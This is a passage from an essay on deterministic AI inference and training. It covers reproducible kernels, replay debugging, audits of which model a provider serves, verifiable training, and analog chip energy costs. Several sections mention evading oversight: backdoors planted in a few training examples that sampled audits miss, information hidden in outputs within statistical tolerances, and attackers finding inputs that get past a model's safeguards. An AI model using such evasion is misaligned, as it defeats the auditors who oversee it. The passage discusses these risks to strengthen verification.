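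The lab measured speed on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42. That is 62% more time than the original 26 seconds, or 38% less output per second. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mistakenly reports the increase in time as a 61.5% loss of throughput, which would mean the job took about 68 seconds.

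The kernels were slow partly because they were early versions. Gond and colleagues found that the matrix multiplication kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second on a task where Nvidia's library reached 527 trillion. The kernel didn't split sums to keep more cores busy, and it didn't use some of the chip's newer features.

### When the trainer and the sampler disagree

Rounding differences can do more damage in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, the answers are scored, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program and adjust the weights with another, because each is fast at its job. The two programs add numbers in different orders, so they round differently and assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The training program then adjusts the weights as if the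 answers had been sampled from the probabilities it calculates, although they were sampled from slightly different ones.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. In the plain version, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the time the gap between the two programs' probabilities jumped. In the second, the lab applied a standard statistical correction, multiplying each answer's influence by the ratio of the two probabilities, and training went smoothly. Training also went smoothly in the third, where the lab instead made the two programs' arithmetic bitwise identical, which kept the gap at exactly zero.

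Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a different training setup. In their ordinary run, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's success rate on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With matching arithmetic, training was still stable at step 600 and the reward reached 0.843. They compared one run of each kind on a small model, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training collapses.

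### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

The developers of SGLang, another program for serving models, adopted the batch-invariant kernels within the month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two additions. First, the deterministic mode splits long prompts into chunks only at fixed points. SGLang normally splits them wherever there is room in the batch, which changes how the numbers are grouped. Second, users can set a seed for each request, which fixes the "random" choices at temperatures above 0. In 50 trials with varied batches, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

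Setting a seed doesn't guarantee the same answer. According to SGLang's user guide *deterministic inference*, a request's seed takes effect even when deterministic mode is off. The random draws then repeat, but the scores can still change with the batch.

Gond and colleagues objected that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch even when only one needs a deterministic answer. In their test, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

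The LLM-42 system first generates text with the ordinary fast kernels. It then recomputes the recent tokens in a block of fixed size, so that the order of addition is the same every time. If the two versions agree, the user receives the text. If they don't, the system keeps everything before the first disagreement, replaces the first mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there. Every check confirms at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. With LLM-42, the same eleven requests ran at 911 tokens per second.

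The extra computation LLM-42 needs depends on how often it has to discard work. Zhao and colleagues found that it discarded 18% of its tokens on Qwen3-8B, 24% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a tiny difference can send a token to a different sub-network, after which the two calculations have little in common. If they are right, LLM-42 is poorly suited to many of the largest models, which are also mixture-of-experts models.

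The CoRun system keeps the fast kernels and controls the shape of the batch. Most of these kernels treat every place in a batch alike as long as the batch's total size stays the same. CoRun reads each prompt by itself, then generates the answers in a batch of exactly 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy entries. Its designers prove by induction that the same request must produce the same text each time. Reading the prompt alone always leaves the model in the same state. From that state, the fixed batch gives the same scores and the request's own seed gives the same choice of word, so the model starts the next word in the same state on every run.

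Padding wastes computation when a server has few active requests. With only one, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places. BlockLock avoids much of this waste. It sorts prompts into classes by length and gives each prompt a row of fixed width, so the GPU can process several together without one affecting the layout of another. Its guarantee holds when the other requests in a batch change, but only if the batch size stays the same, whereas batch-invariant kernels also allow the size to change. BlockLock is also slower when the prompts in a batch vary widely in length. On one group of code-editing requests, it took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching.

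*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a way to split sums without changing the result. One attention kernel processes a whole text on one core, and another divides the text among several cores when the first would leave many cores idle. The engineers designed the second kernel to add the numbers in the same order as the first, so the server can use either one.

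Detent takes this idea further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs often vary because the server chooses among kernels according to the batch. Detent analyses the program that makes this choice and finds the few values that engineers must fix in advance. Llama-3.1-70B needed only six. The best values depend on the traffic, so the system spends 10 to 20 minutes tuning them for each type of work. If the traffic changes afterwards, the tuned values can slow the server down. In the worst case, processing scientific articles with settings tuned for chat took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings.

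### Testing a guarantee and proving it

Most of these systems rely on tests, which may miss cases. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts with a formal definition. A system is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and seed, on the same model and equipment, get bitwise identical scores at every position that both reach. The definition is not specific to batches, so it also covers other ways a server may vary its work, such as reusing stored results when two prompts begin alike.

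Qin and colleagues then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention kernels. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations passed all 784 comparisons. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every type. In one case, the length of the longest text in the batch determined which version of a kernel the server used. Qin and colleagues don't necessarily call these results bugs, since the modes may never have promised this level of consistency. But users can't assume that a deterministic mode works for every model.

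Vosti comes with a machine-checked proof that its scheduling and storage never change a request's scores, and with automated proofs about its kernels. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, so it doesn't cover the faulty chips described earlier. It also doesn't show that the answers are right, since a system that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition. So far, Vosti runs only on a single GPU.

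### Why training is harder to repeat

Training involves random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the examples. A seed makes these choices repeatable. When several copies of a model work in parallel, each needs its own seed. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide to the reinforcement-learning program verl, explains that verl adds each copy's number to a common seed. The copies then produce different text, but each copy produces the same text again in a second run.

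Thread timing does matter in training. After measuring a network's error, the software works backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight. Many cores contribute to the same totals, and fast kernels let them add their contributions in whatever order they finish. The simplest fix is to make the cores take turns, which leaves some of them waiting. *DASH* (2026) reports that this reduces the speed of the backward step in FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, by up to 37.9%. Its better schedule for the turns made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each core its own storage, then added up the stored results in a fixed order.

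*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) lets the cores add in any order and still get the same total. Before adding, every core rounds its contribution to a multiple of the same fixed step, so the cores are adding whole numbers of steps. If the step is 1, 1000, 4 and 4 add up to 1008 in any order, as they would in Loihi 2's fixed-point arithmetic. The step must be small enough to keep the error down but large enough that the total fits in the register, so the software first calculates an upper limit for the total. On an H100, this kernel was 5% faster than the fastest nondeterministic one, so determinism no longer has to slow down this part of training.

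Large models raise a further problem because they need several chips. Each chip computes part of a sum, and the chips then combine their parts. LMSYS reported that its deterministic mode worked on one or two chips, while larger groups needed further changes. Two chips need only one addition, and a + b always rounds to the same value as b + a, but with three or more chips the grouping of the additions can again change the result. Later systems fix the order for larger groups, but a model spread over four chips may still give different results from the same model spread over eight. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, by Xin and colleagues, describes a method for this case that arranges all the additions in one fixed tree, whatever the number of chips.

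Moving to another generation of chips usually breaks the match as well. Zhao and colleagues exclude other hardware, kernel versions and number formats from CoRun's guarantee. Qi and colleagues say that moving from Nvidia's Ampere chips to the newer Hopper ones changes the order of addition. But digital rounding follows exact rules, so one machine can in principle imitate another. Xin and colleagues mention Hawkeye, a program that repeats a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

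In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that changing as little as one weight early in training reliably produced a different network. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, slightly changed the copy, and then trained both on the same examples in the same order, with every other source of randomness removed. When they mixed the final weights of the two networks in various proportions, the mixtures made more errors than either network, which indicates that training had found two separate solutions.

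The same small change had no such effect later in training. Networks that had gone through a first round of training were far more stable, although more of this training made some language models less stable. The distance between the two copies also didn't grow exponentially, unlike the distance between nearby starting values in the chaotic formula 4x(1 − x). The two networks performed about equally well, so a developer who only wants a good model can ignore the difference. But a developer can't recreate a particular model from scratch, because one rounding difference in the first steps might produce a different network.

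### What determinism costs now

The developers of each inference system measured its cost themselves, mostly against ordinary serving.

| System | Reported by | Output stays the same despite | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, September 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | changes in batch size | 62% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, September 2025 | LMSYS | changes in the batch, including a mix of short and long prompts | 34% more time on average |
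| LLM-42, January 2026 | Gond and colleagues | changes in the batch, for chosen requests | 3% more delay when 2% of requests are deterministic |
| CoRun, August 2026 | Zhao and colleagues | other requests and order of arrival | 68% more time for one step of generation |
| Vosti, September 2026 | Qin and colleagues | changes in the batch and reuse of stored results, with a proof | slower than ordinary serving, but generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
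| BlockLock, November 2026 | Qi and colleagues | other requests, at one batch size | 5% to 7% more time |
| Detent, November 2026 | Xin and colleagues | changes in the batch | 4% to 17% more delay per token |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, chips and workloads differ. BlockLock's figures come from batches of only four requests. Rival teams also get different results for the same system. With 2% of requests deterministic, LLM-42 took 3% longer than ordinary serving in its developers' tests, but about 20% longer when Xin and colleagues adapted it to a newer version of SGLang and a faster H100.

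Detent's figures are the most informative about large models, since they come from a 70-billion-weight model and a mixture-of-experts model, each running on four GPUs. In the same tests, SGLang's built-in deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as ordinary serving, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The highest ratios exaggerate the gap, because a slower server keeps falling further behind under heavy load. But in the two cases Xin and colleagues describe where each system ran within its capacity, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent. Most of the slowdown in the built-in modes therefore comes from slow kernels, and only a small part from determinism itself.

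According to the verl guide, deterministic training usually reduces throughput by 10% to 30%, or more if a second model does the scoring. The guide recommends full determinism only for debugging and research. Detent's reinforcement-learning runs took up to 18% longer per token. DeepSeek-V4's developers used deterministic, batch-invariant kernels in pre-training, later training and inference, which is the best evidence that the approach works at full scale. Their report calls the overhead "minimal" but doesn't quantify it.

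With the best current methods, a digital chip takes roughly 5% to 20% longer to produce a deterministic answer, and uses about 5% to 20% more energy if its power draw stays the same. The operator also has to keep the software, the chips and the number of chips the same, and test each new model. Programmers gave up repeatability on digital chips to gain speed, and they can restore it by changing the software, but software changes can't remove the physical noise in an analog circuit.

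## What reproducibility buys for safety and oversight

Deterministic answers now take perhaps 5% to 20% more computing time, so supporters of deterministic AGI have to show that repeatability is worth the extra time. They argue that engineers can fix a fault more easily if they can reproduce it, that outsiders can check which model did a piece of work by redoing it, and that a model's history is more trustworthy if someone can repeat its training. Working systems support all three claims, but in each case, methods that need less computing time provide part of the benefit without exact repeatability.

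### Finding and repeating a rare failure

Suppose a system does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, on average. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is 0.999ⁿ, so engineers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. This holds both for a noisy system and for a deterministic one tested on 3,000 different inputs. But if the system is deterministic and the engineers saved the input that caused the failure, they can repeat it at will and change one part at a time until they find the cause. If the failure depended on chance, they will need another 1,000 runs, on average, to see it again.

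Repairs are easier to test on a system that can replay a failure exactly, because a single run shows whether the repair changes the outcome in the recorded case. If the system can't replay failures, and the failure occurred in 1 run in 1,000 before the repair, one clean run is almost no evidence that the repair worked. Engineers need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate has fallen below 1 in 1,000, so testing ten possible repairs could take 30,000 runs. A replayable system also needs broad testing, since a repair may work only in the recorded case, but engineers can leave that until they have a promising repair.

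Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had trouble of this kind in August and September 2025. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one bug that sometimes removed the most likely word from the list of candidates. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models they suspected was affected, and reversed the software change there as a precaution. Privacy rules also limited their access to users' conversations, so they often lacked the input needed for a replay.

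The main objection is that engineers can record a model's output instead of recomputing it. An AI agent, a system in which a language model operates tools such as a web browser, consists largely of ordinary software around the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the model as the one unpredictable part, records its output, and reuses that output when the rest of the program runs again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) used recordings to turn six failures into repeatable tests. All six tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code, and a full replay needed no calls to a model. The sample was small and the models were simulated, but the method would work just as well with a model on noisy hardware.

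In a larger test, reported in *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 200 web tasks to three systems of cooperating agents and collected 536 failures. Running a failed task again reproduced the failure only 68% of the time, even at temperature 0. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point and then letting the system continue raised this to 81%. The rate probably stayed below 100% because the model generated everything after that point afresh.

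The replays also made repairs easier to judge. When a system retries a task from the start and succeeds, nobody can tell whether a repair worked or the model succeeded by chance. Replaying the history and correcting one suspicious step fixed 20.2% of the failures in a single attempt, while the methods that started the whole task over fixed at most 6.9% in three attempts.

A recording shows what the model did, but not what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. To find out whether a warning in the prompt would have prevented a failure, engineers have to run the model again. If the model is deterministic, any difference in its output must come from the changed prompt. They should still try several wordings, because a trivial change might have had the same effect. If the model is noisy, they need many runs with the warning and many without it. Recording a model's words takes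 little space, but engineers would need a record of the noise in billions of operations to replay the internal steps that led to those words on an analog chip.

### Checking which model did the work

Customers who pay for a particular model can't easily tell whether they are getting it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the published weights. A provider can save money by using a smaller model or storing the weights in fewer bits. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face a similar problem, since each would want to know what the others' data centres were computing.

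*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how an auditor could verify a provider's AI inference. The provider logs every request and output, along with the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and the batch size at each step. It also stores a hash of some numbers from late in the calculation. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same code. The auditor later picks entries at random, reruns them and compares the hashes.

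If a fraction p of the entries is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

As with the rare failure, if 0.1% of the entries are false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of catching at least one. The total number of entries hardly matters, so auditing a large service takes a tiny share of its computing power. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 typical requests would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

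Sampling is much worse at catching isolated events. If one entry in a billion is false, 3,200 checks have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of finding it. An audit like this could show that a company doesn't routinely swap models, but it would probably miss a single disastrous action. Rerunning everything would catch it, but *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that a customer who repeats all the work gains nothing by sending it to someone else.

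Cankaya's experiments suggest that such audits don't require slower, batch-invariant kernels. Ordinary fast software gave bitwise identical results under the same logged conditions, even on different cards of the same model. The exceptions were kernels that used atomic adds, which appeared in some models with compressed weights. Auditors would have to look for other exceptions too, since Qi and colleagues found an Nvidia attention kernel whose results varied even with a fixed batch. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and in one test it matched all 71 million internal values it was compared with.

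Rounding differences can provide evidence that a provider secretly added a request to a batch. The extra request changes the batch size, which may alter the rounding of the other results so that the hashes no longer match. Batch-invariant kernels make replay simpler, but they also remove this evidence.

An auditor normally needs the weights to rerun a model's computation, but developers of the most capable models keep them secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that customers rerun parts of the computation inside a secure area of a processor. Cryptographic proofs would avoid rerunning altogether, but they are far too slow. By one estimate, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days.

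### Repeating the training

Auditors can apply the same idea to training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor repeats the training, and both the trainer and the auditor save hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If the final weights differ, they compare hashes from the halfway point, then from the middle of the half where the runs diverged, and so on. With 1,024 saved points, they need only about ten comparisons to find the stage where the runs diverged, and a judge can then repeat just that stage.

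This works only if honest runs match exactly, but different types of GPU round differently. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer and auditor calculate with extra digits and then round each intermediate result, which removes most small discrepancies. Rounding doesn't help when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If they are rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in borderline cases, and the auditor copies those choices. The method produced identical weights on three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The models were tiny by current standards; the larger had 117 million weights.

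Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extended reproducible training to a model with 1.6 billion weights. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that performs every addition in a fixed order and produces identical bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Where the chips differ, the software limits all of them to what the least capable can do. For instance, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes the other chips do the same. Gensyn published the training data, a copy of the weights from every hundredth step and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, and many volunteers together could replay the whole run.

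Auditors would need to check every training step. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, with only a few training examples, so a check of 1% of the steps would probably miss it. Matching results exactly across different hardware also slowed training to about a fifth of the speed of well-optimized ordinary software on the same 48 GPUs. Repeatability on unchanged hardware usually reduces speed by only 10% to 30%. Partly because of the slowdown, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and Open-1B scored lower on standard tests.

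### Whether a tolerance is enough

Auditors could avoid much of this expense by accepting results that are close but not identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. The auditor's model reads the provider's text and, using the same seed, works out which word it would have chosen next at each position. Its choice matches the provider's more than 98% of the time. Comparing two finished texts wouldn't work, because one different word usually changes everything after it.

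When the provider's word differs from the one the auditor's model picks, the auditor measures the gap between their scores. Suppose that, after adding the seeded random numbers, the auditor's model gives "river" a score of 5.02 and "stream" 5.00. If the provider's text has "stream", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "lake", with a score of 3.10, the gap is 1.92, which suggests a different model or different settings. One large gap proves little, so the auditor averages the gaps over many words.

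In tests, this method could distinguish a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took a few thousand tokens to detect. The method worked less well when the auditor had to allow for several kinds of hardware that an honest provider might use. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the normal differences between two types of Nvidia GPU were large enough to hide a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The auditor could detect this change by using the same hardware as the provider, or by giving more weight to rare large differences.

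Whether a small difference matters depends on the purpose of the check. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) varied only the arithmetic that a 4-billion-weight language model used to make 204,204 yes-or-no decisions on records about income, employment, mortgages and hospital patients. Standard 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as 64-bit arithmetic on all three GPUs tested. A faster, less precise format changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another. Only 38% of the decisions that changed on either GPU changed on both.

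None of these changes affected whether the model passed the main tests of fairness between groups. In an additional analysis, the faster format moved one gap between groups from 0.04999 to 0.0501, just over the limit of 0.05. A tolerance would therefore be adequate for most conclusions about groups, but not for explaining a rejection to a person whose score is right at the threshold.

A dishonest provider is harder to handle because it can deliberately keep its deviations within the tolerance. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that statistical checks can limit but not eliminate the information someone could hide in a model's output. Tighter limits help. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each type of operation and narrows any dispute to a single operation. Requiring bitwise identical results leaves no room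 for small deviations in the work an auditor checks, and makes the check a simple pass or fail.

Checking that outputs match within a tolerance is therefore enough to catch most substitutions and faults, but requiring bitwise identity is better against someone determined to cheat. This gives deterministic hardware a limited advantage. Auditors could still check an analog chip statistically, but analog chips differ from one another and from run to run. The tolerance would have to be wider than for two GPUs, so it would probably hide larger deviations.

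### Hatta's seven requirements

Masayuki Hatta of Surugadai University in Japan goes further and proposes reproducibility as a rule for AGI. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* starts from copyleft, a type of software licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified program to provide its source code under the same terms. Source code is useful for checking a program only if the program really came from it. Some software projects therefore use reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets a bitwise identical program. Hatta wants the same for AGI, defined here as AI that can repeatedly improve itself or make copies of itself, and sets out seven requirements:

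1. Developers list every input to training, including the exact data, code, settings, and starting weights or seed.
2. They make training deterministic. Where that isn't feasible, they state a "reproducibility budget", which says how far results may differ and which statistical test will decide.
3. They specify the software and hardware, or supply replacements for operations that vary between machines.
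4. Independent organizations retrain the system, or at least rerun it, and publish hashes of the results.
5. A signed log, to which entries can only be added, records every change the system makes to itself, including intermediate versions, new training code and data it generated for its own use.
6. Every modified version must also be reproducible and open to audit.
7. The rules must be affordable, so they should begin with small, specialized models and allow outsiders to rebuild only samples of the training.

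Open-1B shows that developers can meet most of the requirements on inputs, training and hardware for a small model, and it gives outsiders the tools to check the result. It doesn't test the requirements on self-modification, because it doesn't modify itself.

To meet the sixth requirement, a system would have to reject any improvement that made its successor impossible to reproduce. Hatta admits that this is an open research problem and that no existing design demonstrably meets the requirement. Taken strictly, it would stop an AGI from moving itself to noisy hardware, however much energy the move might save, unless the reproducibility budget allowed for the noise.

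Making checks more affordable makes them less thorough. Hatta would let outsiders rebuild only part of the training, but a partial rebuild could miss a backdoor planted with only a few examples. Hatta also recognizes that expensive rules could favour large companies, and suggests scaling the obligations to the model's size and use.

Even a complete record wouldn't show that a system was safe. The audit by Donaghy and colleagues proves which data went into a model, but they say it doesn't remove the model's biases. If the model learned something harmful from that data, it will learn the same thing in an exact replay of its training.

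### Where repeatability doesn't help

As Lee argued, a record of every step doesn't explain a decision. Luan and colleagues gave three trained annotators the full record of each of the 536 failures and asked them to find the earliest step that someone could have corrected. All three chose the same step in only 74% of cases, even though the records contained readable messages and actions.

A deterministic model can also be reliably harmful, and a careless test may not reveal it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns against judging a model only by its answers at temperature 0, because people often use it at higher temperatures. Suppose a harmful answer has a 2% chance of appearing at the higher temperature people use. A test at temperature 0 may never produce it, but 100 random draws at the higher temperature would have an 87% chance of producing it at least once. Deterministic hardware still allows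 this broader kind of test, since testers can try many seeds on a digital chip and replay any that produce harmful answers.

Identical copies share every fault. Suppose three systems vote on each decision, and each is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million. But three identical deterministic copies with the same input always agree, so the majority will still be wrong once in 1,000 cases. The two navigation computers on Ariane 5 failed together for the same reason. A million copies in the same situation would all be right or all be wrong. But engineers who find the fault can correct it in every copy at once.

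Running copies of a model on noisy hardware wouldn't necessarily make their mistakes independent. Copies with the same weights have the same flaws from training, so a situation that reliably causes an error in one will probably cause it in the others. Systems with different designs and training data are a better safeguard against shared mistakes, and they can all run on deterministic chips.

Reproducibility also helps attackers. Someone with a copy of a deterministic system can search in private for an input that gets past its safeguards, and that input will then work on every identical copy under the same conditions. Noise offers limited protection. If it made the input work only 30% of the time, an attacker who could try ten times would still have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Randomness is more useful for choosing which requests to audit. Karvonen and colleagues point out that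 if auditors always test at temperature 0, a provider could use the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Auditors can avoid this by sampling ordinary traffic at random, which doesn't require noisy hardware.

Finally, real situations seldom repeat exactly. A robot's camera never records quite the same image twice, and a web page may change between visits. Luan and colleagues' replays therefore depend on isolating or restoring the relevant parts of the outside world. Adding even one comma to a prompt creates a new input, and determinism doesn't guarantee that the output will stay the same. Whether or not a system is deterministic, engineers have to test it on many varied examples to learn how it will behave in new situations.

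## How analog chips compute, and what precision costs

Digital chips can repeat a computation exactly for a modest amount of extra energy. Analog chips can't, but their designers hope to save far more energy than that by using the physical properties of the memory circuits to do arithmetic where the data is stored. The savings depend on how precise the results have to be and how much energy the rest of the machine uses.

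### A multiplication array, step by step

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of weights and adding up the products. An analog array does this using a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell's conductance, the current it lets through per volt, represents a weight. IBM's arrays use phase-change memory (PCM). Each cell contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when disordered, according to *Inference and PCM statistical model*, a guide to IBM's simulation software, aihwkit. A partly crystalline cell has a conductance in between, so it can represent many values, not only 0 and 1.

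Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 1, and two outputs. The weights are 3 and 2 for the first output, and 1 and 4 for the second. The correct results are 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 and 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6. The array calculates them like this:

1. Before the network runs, a programming circuit sets the two cells in the first column to 3 and 2 microsiemens (the unit of conductance), and the two in the second column to 1 and 4.
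2. A digital-to-analog converter turns the inputs into 0.2 and 0.1 volts and applies them to the two rows.
3. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. In the first column, the currents are 0.6 and 0.2 microamps.
4. The cells in a column share one wire, so their currents add up. The first column carries 0.8 microamps and the second 0.6.
5. An analog-to-digital converter measures each total in steps of 0.1 microamps and reports 8 and 6.

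A larger array does all its multiplications at once in the same way. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent a negative weight with two cells and subtract one current from the other.

The final conversion rounds away small errors. If the first cell's conductance were 3.2 instead of 3, the first column would carry 0.84 microamps, and the converter would still output 8. At 3.4, the column would carry 0.88 microamps, and the output would be 9.

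### Why moving data costs so much

Engineers measure the energy of chip operations in femtojoules (fJ), or millionths of a billionth of a joule. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, gives typical figures for an older generation of digital chips. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes about 75 fJ, while reading a single byte from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits takes about 1,000 fJ. Designers save energy by reusing each number many times after fetching it, but Murmann still found it hard to get an 8-bit digital unit below 150 to 200 fJ per multiplication.

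An analog array computes with a layer's weights in the cells that store them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, but the chip has to move only the 8,192 inputs and outputs each time it uses the layer.

The saving is smaller on a busy server, because a digital chip there fetches each weight once for a whole batch of requests. A phone or robot that handles one request at a time can save more. The arrays also have to be big enough to hold the whole model. Otherwise the chip must keep loading weights from another memory, which the design was supposed to avoid.

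Digital chips can also compute inside or very close to the memory. Murmann compared chips for networks whose weights and signals take only two values. Mixed analog and digital designs used about 4 fJ or less per multiplication, and fully digital designs with a similar layout came close. So part of the energy saving comes from the layout, and digital chips can get it without analog noise.

### The price of an extra bit

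An analog circuit can hold a number as a voltage on a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Heat makes this voltage fluctuate with a variance of kT/C, where C is the capacitance, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The voltage therefore fluctuates less on a larger capacitor, but charging it to a voltage V takes more energy, CV².

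To store b bits, the circuit divides its range V into 2ᵇ steps. Rounding to the nearest step leaves an error of up to half a step in either direction, and the variance of that error is one twelfth of the step squared, or V²/(12 × 4ᵇ). If heat is to do no more damage than rounding, then:

kT/C ≤ V²/(12 × 4ᵇ)

Rearranging this gives the minimum energy for each stored value:

CV² ≥ 12kT × 4ᵇ

Lundberg's *High-Speed Analog-to-Digital Converter Survey* derives the limit this way, but keeps the thermal noise to a quarter of the rounding noise, which gives a coefficient of 48 instead of the 12 used here. Raising the voltage doesn't lower the minimum energy, because voltage doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the equation. Each extra bit quadruples the minimum, which at room temperature is about 0.013 fJ for 4 bits, 3.3 fJ for 8 and 830 fJ for 12.

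Digital circuits need much less additional power for extra precision than analog ones do. According to ACM Queue, their power grows only slightly faster than the number of bits. A multiplier's power grows faster, roughly with the square of the number of bits, because every bit of one number has to be multiplied by every bit of the other. Going from 8 bits to 16 therefore makes a digital multiplication take about four times as much power. For an analog circuit limited by thermal noise, *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) gives the factor for addition as (2⁸)², or about 65,000.

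Other limits on precision are usually tighter than thermal noise. Lundberg reports that overcoming the small differences between transistors in fast circuits takes about 100 times as much power as overcoming thermal noise alone. The table shows the size of this effect. Its digital column is scaled from Murmann's 75 fJ for 16 bits, on the assumption that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. All the figures are rough and leave out memory and converters.

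| Bits | Analog, thermal limit (fJ) | Analog, 100 times the limit (fJ) | Digital (fJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.013 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 20 | 11 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 330 | 19 |
| 10 | 52 | 5,200 | 29 |
| 12 | 830 | 83,000 | 42 |

If thermal noise were the only limit, digital arithmetic would start to use less energy than analog somewhere between 9 and 10 bits. Accounting for mismatched transistors lowers that crossover to between 5 and 6 bits. Murmann estimates that analog circuits can typically use less energy below 8 bits.

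Sarpeshkar analysed this crossover in 1998. Analog circuits are more efficient at low precision because their physics performs operations such as addition with almost no extra resources, while digital circuits are more efficient at high precision because they need few extra resources for each added bit. Sarpeshkar's proposed mixture of the two spreads the information over many wires, each with moderate precision. By the formula, one wire carrying 8 bits needs at least 3.3 fJ, but two wires carrying 4 bits each need only 0.026 fJ in total. Splitting the number further saves less and less energy, and every wire needs its own circuitry, so at some point another wire uses more energy than it saves.

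Neural networks suit analog circuits because they often work well with weights of only 4 to 8 bits, but the exact total of 1,024 products of 8-bit numbers can require 26 bits. Storing that many bits in one analog value would take at least 0.2 millijoules, about a million times the energy Murmann's digital units would use for all 1,024 multiplications. Analog chips therefore compute approximate sums, commonly measuring the total to about 8 bits and discarding the rest.

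The resources needed for precision also weaken a theoretical argument for analog machines. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so an ideal machine that used such numbers could solve problems that no digital computer can. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that once the answer has to survive arbitrarily small disturbances, the machine can solve exactly the same problems as a digital computer. They also describe a recent proof that the memory a digital computer needs corresponds to the precision an analog one has to maintain. Each extra bit of memory takes a digital machine the same amount of resources, but the resources an analog circuit needs quadruple with each extra bit of precision.

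### Converters, variation and drift

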